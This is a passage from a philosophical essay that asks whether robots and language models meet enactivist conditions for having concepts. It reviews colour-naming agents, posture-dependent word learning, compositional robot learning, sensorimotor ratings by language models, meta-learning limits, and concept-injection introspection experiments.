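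A better experiment would vary whether people interact with the things they learn about. Some people could learn about unfamiliar devices by operating them, while others watched recordings of the same events. Researchers could then test whether both groups could apply what they had learned to new cases and combine it with other concepts. If the watchers did just as well, that would count against the view that each concept has to come from the thinker's own activity. But an enactivist could still say that the watchers understood the recordings only because they had spent their lives handling other devices. Researchers could not test that reply on humans, because they would need a thinker that had never acted in a world.

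## Robots that acquire categories by acting

People in psychology experiments have already spent years handling things and talking to others. A robot can start with no such history, and its builders can record everything it goes through. Researchers can therefore give a robot only some of what an enactive theory requires and see which abilities develop. If an ability appears, whatever they left out wasn't needed for it, though this doesn't show that the robot is a thinker.

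### Agents that agree on colours

Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, asked how a group of agents could come to share colour categories that nobody had given them. They wanted a design for robots but tested it in computer simulations. Ten agents looked at samples from a set of 1,269 colour chips. All ten had the same simulated colour vision, which located each sample on three scales: light to dark, red to green, and yellow to blue.

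An agent's category consists of one or more units, each of which responds most strongly to one point in the space. A unit's response is

z = exp(−½ Σ ((xᵢ − mᵢ)/σ)²)

where x is the sample, m is the unit's centre, σ is its width, and the sum covers the three dimensions. A sample at the centre gets a response of 1, a sample one width away gets 0.61, and a sample two widths away gets 0.14. The agent puts each sample in the category that responds most strongly.

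In the first experiment, the agents learned alone. In each game, an agent saw four colour samples and had to find a category that fitted one of them, the topic, but none of the others. If it failed, it usually created a new category centred on the topic. Categories it didn't use slowly faded. After 1,000 games the agents succeeded almost every time, but they had divided up the colours differently from one another, even though they had the same vision and the same way of learning.

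Steels and Belpaeme then had the agents talk. The speaker finds a category for the topic and utters a word for that category, making one up from random syllables if it has none. The hearer then points to the sample it identifies as the topic. Each link between a word and a category has a strength, which starts at 0.5. If a hearer has two words for a category, both at 0.5, and one of them leads to a successful game, that word's strength rises to 0.6 and the other's falls to 0.4. The agent will then prefer the stronger word when it speaks. When a game fails, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer can adjust its categories as well as its words.

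As *Cultural Evolution of Categorization* (2018) summarises the results, agents came to share most of their categories when they learned with language, but not when they learned alone. This supports theories that trace concepts to shared practice, because neither the agents' vision nor the samples determined which categories they would settle on. But agents within a population also ended up with almost identical categories when Steels and Belpaeme let the categories evolve genetically instead.

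Although the agents started without categories, their designers had given them a colour space, a shape for categories and rules for the game. This matters for Gärdenfors's claim that natural concepts are convex. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020), in which two small humanoid robots play a colour-naming game, describes such agents as dividing the colour space into convex regions. In Steels and Belpaeme's design, however, the regions must be convex if each category has one unit and all units are equally wide. In that case, their convexity results from the design and is not independent evidence for Gärdenfors's claim.

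*Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) points out that the signals in this and similar simulations were simple tokens without structure. An agent could use its word for red but couldn't combine it with another word, so the experiment doesn't test the Generality Constraint. The agents also had no use for colours outside the game. Steels and Belpaeme motivate the game with someone who has to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones by colour, but their agents didn't eat, and the program picked the topic at random.

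### The Talking Heads

Steels had already tried a similar game with real cameras, in a series of public installations that began in 1999 (*The Talking Heads experiment*, Steels 2015). Two cameras that could turn and tilt faced a board of coloured geometric shapes. The agents were programs that travelled over the internet and took turns using the cameras in different cities. Members of the public could create agents and teach them words.

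Each agent started with a few sensory channels, such as an object's position, size and colour. It formed categories by dividing a channel in two, for example into the left and right halves of the scene, and could divide each half again. It added divisions at random and pruned those that didn't help it in the game. This resembles the loop that Kaipainen and colleagues describe, in which an infant keeps a distinction that proves useful. Unlike the agent, though, the infant picks a distinction because it looks likely to help.

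The meanings of words shifted with use. A French speaker taught an agent the word "droite", whose main meaning was at first "to the right", then "at the bottom", and then "very much to the right". This could happen because an object can be both on the right and at the bottom, so two agents can communicate successfully while understanding a word differently. In London, trains running under the gallery shook the cameras out of position. The agents then pointed at the wrong things, and their vocabularies sometimes became chaotic. Their language depended on being able to point at the same objects as well as on exchanging words.

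Steels chose the game, so the agents' goals came from outside. Robots in an earlier project at his laboratory had something closer to needs. These small vehicles had to recharge at a station, but lamps drained the same energy supply, so the robots had to dim the lamps by pushing against the cylinders that held them. Critics saw no more than a rat's intelligence in these robots. Steels agreed and decided that language might be the missing element, but the agents that then developed a language had no energy supply to maintain. Many enactivists would want the same machine to have both language and needs.

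### Posture and the word "modi"

In *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects*, Morse, Benitez and colleagues (2015) gave the body a larger part in learning. They used iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child, and tested their model's predictions on infants.

The experimenter showed the robot one object on its left and another on its right, twice each. Then, with neither object in view, the experimenter drew the robot's attention to the left and said "modi". The experimenter showed each object again in its usual place, then put both in a new place and tested which one the robot connected with the word.

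The robot's program had one network for words, one for what objects looked like and one for posture, meaning the angles of the eyes, head and torso. The word and object networks were not directly connected. When the robot heard "modi" while looking left, the program linked the word to that posture, which it had already linked to the object on the left. The robot chose the correct object in 71 per cent of tests, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When it sat for the naming and stood for everything else, or the other way round, it did no better than chance.

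Morse and colleagues then tried this with 16-month-olds, who sat or stood on a parent's lap. The infants also chose correctly 71 per cent of the time when their posture stayed the same, but only 41 per cent of the time when it changed for the naming, which did not differ reliably from chance. The close match between the robot and the infants is less impressive because the robot's results come from the learning rate that best fitted the infants' data, but the same pattern appeared at a much higher learning rate.

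Another version of the experiment makes it less likely that standing up just distracted the infants. The experimenter named a toy while it was in the place where the infants had previously seen the other toy, so infants who relied on location would tend to choose the wrong one. A change of posture made infants more likely to choose the correct toy, whereas a distraction should have made them do worse.

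The robot shows that knowledge can depend on the body without appearing to. It could find the "modi" in a new place, as if it had stored a fact about the object and the word, although it linked them only through posture. However, the designers chose to link them this way. The infants' results show that posture affects how they learn a word, but not whether their knowledge of the word continues to depend on posture. The experiment is also weak evidence about systematicity, since the robot learned one word for one of two objects. The robot also had no purpose of its own in learning the word. It turned towards whatever moved, and the experimenters decided what it should learn.

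### Combinations the robot had never practised

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024; journal version 2025), Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues tested recombination directly, using a robot arm and blocks in five colours. Pairing each colour with eight actions, such as grasping a block, moving it left or putting it on the green one, gave 40 combinations.

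A programmed controller moved the real arm through each task ten times while the researchers recorded video and joint angles. They then trained a neural network to predict the images, the joint angles and the sentence describing the task. To link language to movement, the network produced one list of ten numbers from the sentence and another from the movement. Training penalised the squared difference between the two lists, which forced them to share a structure.

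To plan, the program kept the trained connections fixed and searched for internal values that made the network predict the command sentence. The images and joint angles the network predicted along with the sentence were its plan. The experiment tested whether the network could plan actions for new combinations of words, such as "grasp yellow" when it had trained on "grasp red" and "move yellow left".

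The network could often carry out combinations it had not been trained on. A follow-up from the same laboratory, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), reports success rates on untrained combinations after training on about 80 per cent of all combinations. The rate rose from 57 per cent with three colours and three actions to 71 per cent with five colours and eight actions. When the network failed, its plan usually had either the colour or the action wrong, but not both. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also examined the network's internal values and found that actions were arranged in much the same way for every colour. Similar movements were close together, as one would expect from Gärdenfors's idea of a space of actions.

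This is better evidence of systematicity than recombined sentences alone, because the network connected new combinations with appropriate movements and its internal states had a matching structure. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues claim only a "rudimentary" level of systematicity, which seems right. Even in the best case, the network failed on more than a quarter of the untrained combinations. Its input sentences were also already divided into words, so some of the structure came from human language. The network planned the movements without carrying them out, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues warn that a one-pixel error in its images could put a real gripper several centimetres off.

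The network also didn't learn by acting. It learned from movements that a programmed controller had made, and people gave it every goal.

### A robot with curiosity

Tinker and colleagues let a simulated robot find out for itself how to move. The robot looked like a small crane truck, with two wheels and an arm. It received commands such as "push red pillar left", each made up of one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes. It trained on only 60 of the 180 possible combinations.

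The robot received separate rewards for obeying the command, varying its movements, and curiosity. The curiosity reward measures how much an observation changes the robot's expectations. In a simplified case, an object has one of two possible shapes. If the robot initially assigns each shape a probability of 50 per cent, and a closer look raises one to 90 per cent, the reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If looking doesn't change the probabilities, the reward is zero.

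The robot at first mastered only the commands it practised and generalised later, as young children seem to do with verbs. It eventually carried out 85 per cent of the untrained commands. When the vocabulary allowed only 48 commands and the robot again practised a third of them, the success rate fell to 29 per cent. Tinker and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the vocabulary. However, the robot with the larger vocabulary also practised 60 different commands instead of 16, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a larger vocabulary from that of more varied practice.

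These results help enactive theories explain how a crow's know-how, for example, could combine in new ways. The robot shows that a system can learn skills by trying things out and then recombine them, without a programmer writing rules for combining symbols. But the network still has internal states that stand for verbs and colours, so a defender of representations could also cite the result as support.

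Tinker and colleagues let the trained robot see the scene once, then replaced its camera images with its own predictions. It still touched the top of a yellow pillar that it could no longer see. Halfway through training, it had instead wandered off and predicted an object that wasn't there. This is a simple way of dealing with something absent, but it falls short of endogenous control because the robot began only when commanded.

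A tutor set those commands and also told the robot whenever it happened to achieve a different goal. Curiosity gave the robot a reason to explore that didn't depend on any particular command, but its designers chose that reward too. Curiosity wasn't essential, since robots without it reached only 41 per cent in the same training time but 81 per cent after twice as long.

### Using a robot to specify experience

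Tinker and colleagues could display what their robot predicted it would see. In *Synthetic Phenomenology* (2007), Ron Chrisley and Parthemore had instead used a robot's expectations to try to specify the non-conceptual content of visual experience, the part that doesn't depend on the concepts a creature has.

Words are poorly suited to describing experience that doesn't involve concepts, because words express concepts. Saying that a frog sees a fly on a lily pad describes its view with concepts it probably lacks. A photograph avoids that problem but leaves out what the creature is ready to see next. Chrisley and Parthemore therefore used a Sony Aibo, a robot dog, with expectations about what its camera would receive if it turned its head. A picture built from these expectations can include parts of the scene that the camera isn't pointing at. This is close to the sensorimotor theory's account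 of seeing a whole tomato.

Chrisley and Parthemore use the robot to model a possible organism, and the picture specifies what that organism's experience would be like. They don't claim that the robot itself has this experience. The method needs a robot with the right body and expectations, but the robot doesn't have to be conscious. So even a very detailed display of what a robot expects to see would not be evidence that the robot sees anything.

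### Robots that learn from recordings

The best-known robots of 2025 and 2026 use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, often operated by people by remote control. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) was an early example. In 2025 Physical Intelligence demonstrated π0.5, a model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

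Such robots can follow far more varied instructions than the robot arm or the simulated crane truck. Judged by systematicity alone, they would be the best candidates for having concepts, but they fit the enactive account of where concepts come from less well. Steels's agents worked out for themselves which differences to mark, whereas a robot trained on recordings adopts distinctions people have already made, such as the one between a plate that goes in the sink and one that goes in the cupboard.

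The contrast is not absolute, since children also adopt distinctions from others, and some of these robots now learn from their own attempts. Later in 2025, Physical Intelligence trained a model called π*0.6 partly on its own successes and failures at tasks such as making espresso, along with corrections from people. What happened to the robot therefore changed the model, unlike in SayCan, though people still decided what counted as good espresso.

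### Comparing approaches to AI

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask which approaches to AI come closest to enactive ideas. They favour reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. Sutton is one of the founders of that field, but he and Rafiee openly discuss what it lacks.

| Enactive idea | Systems that learn from fixed data | Reinforcement learning |
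|---|---|---|
| Experience: continual interaction with the world | People gather the data, and learning is a one-time process | The system gathers its own data by acting |
| Inseparability of action and perception: perceiving is itself something the agent does | Perception is the passive extraction of information | Action is central to learning, but perception usually still comes first |
| Autonomy: standards of success come from the agent's own organisation | The system neither judges its own success nor sets the standard | The system judges its behaviour by its consequences, but people define the reward |
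| Embodiment: the body shapes what the agent can perceive | Mostly no body | The body is usually a detail of the implementation |

The two columns overlap. Rafiee and Sutton put language models in the first and say these models can't evaluate their own output without an external signal. But many language models now check their own work, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning. Robots with vision-language-action models also belong partly in each column if they learn from both recordings and their own attempts.

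Rafiee and Sutton use traffic lights to show why learning from recordings may not be enough. A system that has watched many videos of traffic lights can predict that red will follow yellow. If the light breaks, they argue, the system has no other way to cope, whereas an enactive system could intervene or explore. This criticism is fair for a system that only predicts videos, but a robot trained on recordings can at least try something, and experiments would be needed to find out how well it handles a broken light. Rafiee and Sutton also distinguish judging one's own success from setting the standard for it, which is more useful here. Tinker and colleagues' robot learned to predict how well its actions would turn out, so it did some of the judging, but its designers set the standard.

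### Conditions that remain unmet

Some enactive conditions are easier to meet than they seem. Parthemore claims that concepts keep changing, and even Steels and Belpaeme's simple agents adapted whenever their surroundings changed. When the experimenters added four new colours to the seven that one group knew, the agents did worse for a while and then formed new categories.

Steels's agents both taught and learned words, so two-way communication is also possible. Tinker and colleagues built a robot that could only receive commands and feedback, but they suggest that future robots should be able to ask for help or clarification. None of these experiments combined a shared language that the agents develop themselves with the ability to recombine words and actions, but there seems to be no reason in principle why engineers couldn't do so.

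The lack of endogenous control is a more serious problem. Each of these robots acts on a command or plays a game that someone else set up, and none raises a question of its own, unlike the person who wonders about flies in January. A designer could have a robot generate its own commands at random, but enactivists would say that it needs a reason to pursue one question instead of another.

None of the robots has anything at stake either. Tinker and colleagues' robot had 30 steps to carry out a command, and if it failed, it began another trial. Steels's vehicles could run out of power, but that would only have stopped them. Rafiee and Sutton admit that it isn't clear what self-maintenance should mean for a machine, and suggest that it might concern the battery, the hardware or what the machine has learned. If maintaining learned skills is enough, engineers could probably build a robot that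 met the condition. But if a thinker has to produce its own body, as the life condition requires, passing every test of learning described here could bring a robot no closer to having concepts.

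## What conceptual structure language models show

The simulated crane truck that learned by trial and error had a vocabulary of 17 words. Language models can use almost any word people write, though most models have never moved an object. Researchers can also read and alter the numbers inside many of these models, so they can look for the marks of a conceptual mind there as well as in the models' behaviour.

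Enactivists who think that only self-producing systems have concepts can accept any result of such tests, because no output from a model could show that the model produces itself. The results matter more to enactivists who tie concepts to skills of perceiving and moving, or to taking part in shared practices.

### What a model knows about smelling flowers

If concepts depend on sensing and moving, a system that learned from text should do worst on the concepts most closely tied to the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They had each model rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Six measured how much people experience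 it through a particular sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it by acting with a particular part of the body, such as the hands or torso.

People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues compared a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. They counted the cases in which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

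| Scales | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely connected with vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study that covered only these two models, reports that the correlation between the models' ratings and people's average ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.76 on the visual scale and from 0.38 to 0.58 for actions with the feet and legs. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and OpenAI has published too little about its training for anyone to isolate the effect of the images. Gemini, which had also learned from images, showed a similar but weaker pattern compared with PaLM.

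The pattern is what a sensorimotor enactivist would expect. But the scales measure how accurately a model describes what human bodies do, not whether it has the concept. An intelligent creature without a nose might misjudge how much people experience flowers by smell, but we wouldn't conclude it had no concept of a flower. These models are also several generations old.

*Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a later study in which models improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings. So a system without a body can learn to give such ratings from what people tell it.

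Encoding these facts may still differ from using them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) found that 21 models gave ratings similar to people's when asked how concepts relate to bodily and social experience. But when the models freely listed properties of abstract concepts, their lists referred to such experience differently from people's lists. Two models in the Gemma 3 family had internal features related to this experience, so missing information alone doesn't explain the difference.

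On Noë's account, rating words is also a very small part of having the concept FLOWER. Sensorimotor enactivists would be more troubled if a model that had learned about movement only from text could handle flowers well as soon as engineers gave it a body. Its knowledge would guide perception and action, although neither had helped to produce it.

### Similar judgements, different typical cases

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, studied how models' concepts relate to one another, which ratings on separate scales don't show. They collected 4.7 million judgements from language models, including some that also handle images, about which of three objects was the odd one out. Given a fly, a frog and a lamp, for example, most people would pick the lamp. The judgements covered 1,854 objects, which can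 form more than a billion sets of three, so the researchers looked for a simpler structure that would predict the answers. They found one with 66 dimensions that people could interpret, in which objects of similar kinds were close together.

This arrangement is much like one of Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, and nobody had given the models its dimensions. It also corresponded to activity in human brain areas that respond to bodies, faces and places. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that when models infer concepts in context, their representations converge on a structure that doesn't depend on the context. This is relevant to reuse because a concept has to stay recognisably the same from one thought to another.

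Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, reached a less favourable conclusion by examining the vectors that more than 40 models use for words. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's, and used a standard procedure to sort each model's vectors into clusters. The clusters' agreement with the human categories was about 0.55 in the best layer of a typical model, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the vectors poorly predicted which members of a category people find typical. If they captured typicality, "robin" would be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

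Shani and colleagues suggest that models compress information more aggressively than people do, at the cost of nuance. They score a grouping by adding the number of bits of information it preserves about each item to a measure of how spread out the vectors in each group are. Lower scores are better. Sorting eight animals into two groups of four preserves log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit, whereas leaving each animal in its own group preserves 3 bits. The models' clusters scored better than human categories, but this is weak evidence that models and people think differently, because the procedure that produced the clusters minimises their spread, which is part of the score.

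The two studies are compatible because Du and colleagues used models' judgements, while Shani and colleagues measured distances between vectors. A model might correctly judge that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin even if a simple measure of distance between its vectors doesn't show this. Shani and colleagues also couldn't test models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors aren't public.

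An enactivist can accept that language models have a humanlike similarity structure and attribute it to the people who wrote the training text. It would be much harder to dismiss a system that kept reshaping its similarity structure to suit its own projects, as the agent in Kaipainen and colleagues' model does, but neither study tests whether language models do this.

### Recombining rules

The Generality Constraint is harder to test in a language model than in a robot, because the model may have seen nearly any ordinary combination of words in its training text. One solution is to use an invented language. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained small neural networks on many miniature languages, each with its own words and rules. One word might stand for a colour, and another might mean that the preceding colour should appear twice. The networks then had to work out the rules of a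 new language from a few examples. They did this so well that many people took the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that networks which only learn associations can't guarantee systematic thought.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, repeated the experiment and got a similar score. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, answered 95.2 per cent of new questions correctly. But 178 of the 200 test languages used sets of rule types that had already occurred together in training, with different words. When Willkomm and colleagues varied the questions more systematically, the network did much worse:

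- Its accuracy fell from 98.4 per cent on inputs of two words to 64.5 per cent on inputs of eight, the longest it had trained on, and to 16.3 per cent on inputs of nine.
- It got every question wrong when a rule produced just one of its inputs, a simple type of rule that never occurred in training.
- It could apply each of two rules correctly and still fail when it had to apply one to the result of the other.

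The last failure is the most damaging, since a thinker who has two rules as reusable units should be able to combine them. The network could handle some new pairings of familiar parts, but Willkomm and colleagues conclude that it hadn't learned the rules as rules. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reports, for example, that in Lake and Baroni's own test the network confused a word for doing something twice with a word for doing it three times, although it had several examples of the second.

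People make mistakes with long sentences too, and nobody concludes that they lack concepts. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that people often rely on rough heuristics in such tasks, and that networks can imitate human mistakes better than purely symbolic programs can. This is a fair reply to the decline with length, but it explains the other failures less well. The network also nearly always stopped after eight symbols, the longest output it had seen in training, even when the correct answer was longer, which looks like a learned habit rather than a lack of memory.

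These were small networks built for one task, so their failures don't show that large language models would fail in the same way. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* considers the evidence about language models more positive. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes research in which larger models and more data led to success on new combinations of tasks, if training covered enough of the possibilities. But it also cites work showing that this coverage isn't always enough.

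Even perfect answers would not show how a system produced them. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) warns against treating systematic behaviour as proof of systematic representations. Researchers could address that concern by finding reusable parts inside a model and showing that it combined them by general rules. That evidence would satisfy a functionalist such as Butlin on this point. An enactivist could agree that the model recombined representations and still ask whether they were concepts for anyone. She would have less reason to raise that question if the same parts also guided the system's actions in the world, as they began to do in Vijayaraghavan and colleagues' robot arm.

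### New proofs and old ideas

Mathematics is a demanding test of productivity, because a long proof combines familiar concepts in a new order and one wrong step can invalidate it. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

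The models couldn't have copied this proof, since nobody had found one before. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the proof was also more than fluent text. A program that prints random combinations of nouns and predicates is no longer a good comparison, because there are far too many possible sequences of steps for blind search to be practical. The models must have had some way of selecting promising combinations.

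This is very good evidence of productivity, but it comes from mathematics, where having a body seems to matter least. Chalmers's thinker without senses could have the concepts TWO and AND. An enactivist can still say that the mathematical concepts belong to the people who developed them, and that the model rearranged their symbols. But then she has to accept that a system can do original mathematics at the highest level without thinking about mathematics. That position is coherent, but it is harder to believe than the claim that a calculator doesn't think about addition.

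Models do less well when ideas can't be checked automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper the models hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that technique's improvement.

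Parthemore's account of salience offers one explanation of the contrast. A system can use a proof checker to find out whether it has succeeded, but a researcher has to see which questions and results matter. If that ability depends on having something at stake, models should find open-ended research harder than proofs. But developers also find it easier to train models on tasks that a computer can check, which would lead to the same result whether or not stakes matter. And people who reuse old ideas still have concepts, so reusing them doesn't show that a model lacks concepts. If models with nothing at stake began to choose important research questions as reliably as good scientists, the explanation from salience would be much less plausible.

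### Inserting a concept into a model

Someone who wonders about flies can also notice that she is thinking about flies. A language model may say the same about itself, but its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, so its report alone proves little. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes a way to check such reports, which Lindsey used on models made by the AI company Anthropic. With the word "dust", it works like this:

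1. The experimenter asks the model to talk about dust and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it answers.
2. The experimenter subtracts the average activations for many other words, which leaves a pattern associated with dust.
3. In a new conversation that doesn't mention dust, the experimenter explains that someone may insert a thought into the model, and asks whether it notices one.
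4. Meanwhile, the experimenter adds the dust pattern to the model's activations.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the insertion and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no insertion, it never reported one. An answer counted only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, because the pattern might simply have made it say "dust", and it could then have inferred the insertion from its own words. Lindsey also inserted patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often, so the patterns weren't just making it say yes to any question.

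Failures were much more common than successes. After Lindsey inserted the pattern for "ocean", the model once denied noticing anything and added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had recognised the inserted concept.

Later studies suggest that the ability is partly hidden. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a model called Qwen-32B hardly ever reported an inserted concept, although its internal activity showed signs of detecting one. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. With the document, the model's answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts they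 had inserted, 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the model was still far from reliable.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ability largely to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It also cites a study in which a little further training allowed models to detect up to 95.5 per cent of insertions and identify 71.2 per cent of the concepts, including concepts that weren't part of that training. Other work it describes suggests that detecting an insertion and identifying the concept are separate abilities, since models often detect an insertion but give a made-up answer about what it is.

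The separation between detecting an anomaly and naming the concept matters for Rosenthal's theory, on which a mental state is conscious if its owner has a suitable thought about it. A model can detect an anomaly without having the thought that it is thinking about dust. Naming the concept comes closer to such a thought, but Lindsey says the experiments don't directly show that the model represents its own state as a thought, and doesn't claim that it has subjective experience.

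An enactivist can accept all these results as evidence of self-monitoring. Di Paolo's simulated robots also responded to their own internal states, and few people would say the robots thought about their concepts. In addition, the experimenter puts the concept into the model, so the experiments test something close to the opposite of endogenous control.

### Thinking about aquariums on request

Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to endogenous control. Lindsey asked models to write a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. As they wrote, their activations matched the pattern for aquariums more closely than usual. When Lindsey told them not to think about aquariums, the match was weaker but still closer than usual. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to asking directly. So a model can keep a concept active while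 writing a sentence unrelated to it.

That is part of what the person in January does when she holds FLY in mind while looking at snow. But she brings the concept to mind herself, whereas the instruction in the experiment contains the word "aquariums". A more convincing experiment would give a model an open-ended problem and look for a concept that became active before any word for it had appeared in the problem or the model's text. If researchers then suppressed the pattern for that concept and the model's reasoning changed, this would show that the model had called up the concept and used it.

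A functionalist could reasonably count this as endogenous control. Barandiaran and Almendros would still say that no individual was in control, because the system has no norms of its own. They would change their verdict only if the model's reason for pursuing the problem came from its own continuing activity, which a single conversation can't show.

### Whether a model can revise its concepts

Parthemore holds that a concept changes, if only slightly, whenever an agent applies it. A language model seems to be the opposite sort of system. Its concepts change during training, as developers adjust its weights (the values it learns), but this adjustment normally stops before people use the model. Shani and colleagues examined OLMo-7B at 57 points in its training. Over the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, the agreement between the model's clusters and human categories rose from almost nothing to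 about 0.45. It then improved more slowly, while the layer that best captured the categories shifted from the 29th to the 23rd.

A model's behaviour can still change while its weights stay fixed, because its activations also depend on its context, the text it is currently processing. Willkomm and colleagues' networks learned each new language from 14 examples without any change to their weights. Many systems based on language models also store notes and reread them later. Such a system can therefore come to treat a concept differently in at least three ways: through changes to its weights, its context or its notes.

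| Source of the change | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The activations | As long as the relevant text stays in the context |
| Stored notes | A file that the system can put back into its context | Until someone, or the system itself, edits or deletes the file |
| Further training | The weights | Until later training changes them again |

If a user tells a model that a large, fairly sour fruit is a new kind of lime, the model can take this into account for the rest of the conversation when it sorts fruit or suggests recipes. In Parthemore's terms, the concept has adapted to a new situation, and the change affects later uses. But the revision is temporary, because a new conversation starts with the same weights and without the earlier text. It may also be unreliable. One of Willkomm and colleagues' networks, which had trained with 15 examples at a time, fell from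 88 to 41 per cent accuracy when they increased the number of examples from 25 to 40. Language models can handle far longer contexts than these small networks, but the result shows that learning from context can depend heavily on how a network was trained.

Stored notes make the change last, but they don't change the model that reads them. Whether this counts as revising a concept depends on whether the concept belongs to the model alone or to the whole system, including the notes. The model alone hasn't learned the correction, since it has to read it again each time, but the whole system's concept of a lime may have changed. One way to find out would be to see how far the change spreads. When a person revises a concept, she often changes her mind about related things too. If the note about limes also changed how the system distinguishes limes from lemons, without a reminder to do so, that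 would look more like a revised concept than a stored fact.

Further training can produce lasting and widespread changes, but developers usually decide when it happens and what counts as an improvement. On the enactive view, a concept changes because the agent's own dealings with the world show that it needs to. Engineers could bring models closer to this by continually updating their weights during use, and some robots already learn from their own successes and failures. But continual change wouldn't be enough for having concepts, since even Steels and Belpaeme's simple agents changed continually.

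Fixed weights also create a difficulty for Kaipainen and colleagues, whose theory does not allow for unchanging concepts. A model that begins every conversation with the same weights and no notes begins with the same way of treating limes, however many people have talked to it about them. If it has the concept LIME, then a concept can be used any number of times without lasting change. Kaipainen and colleagues can deny that the model has the concept, but they would need a reason other than the model's lack of change.
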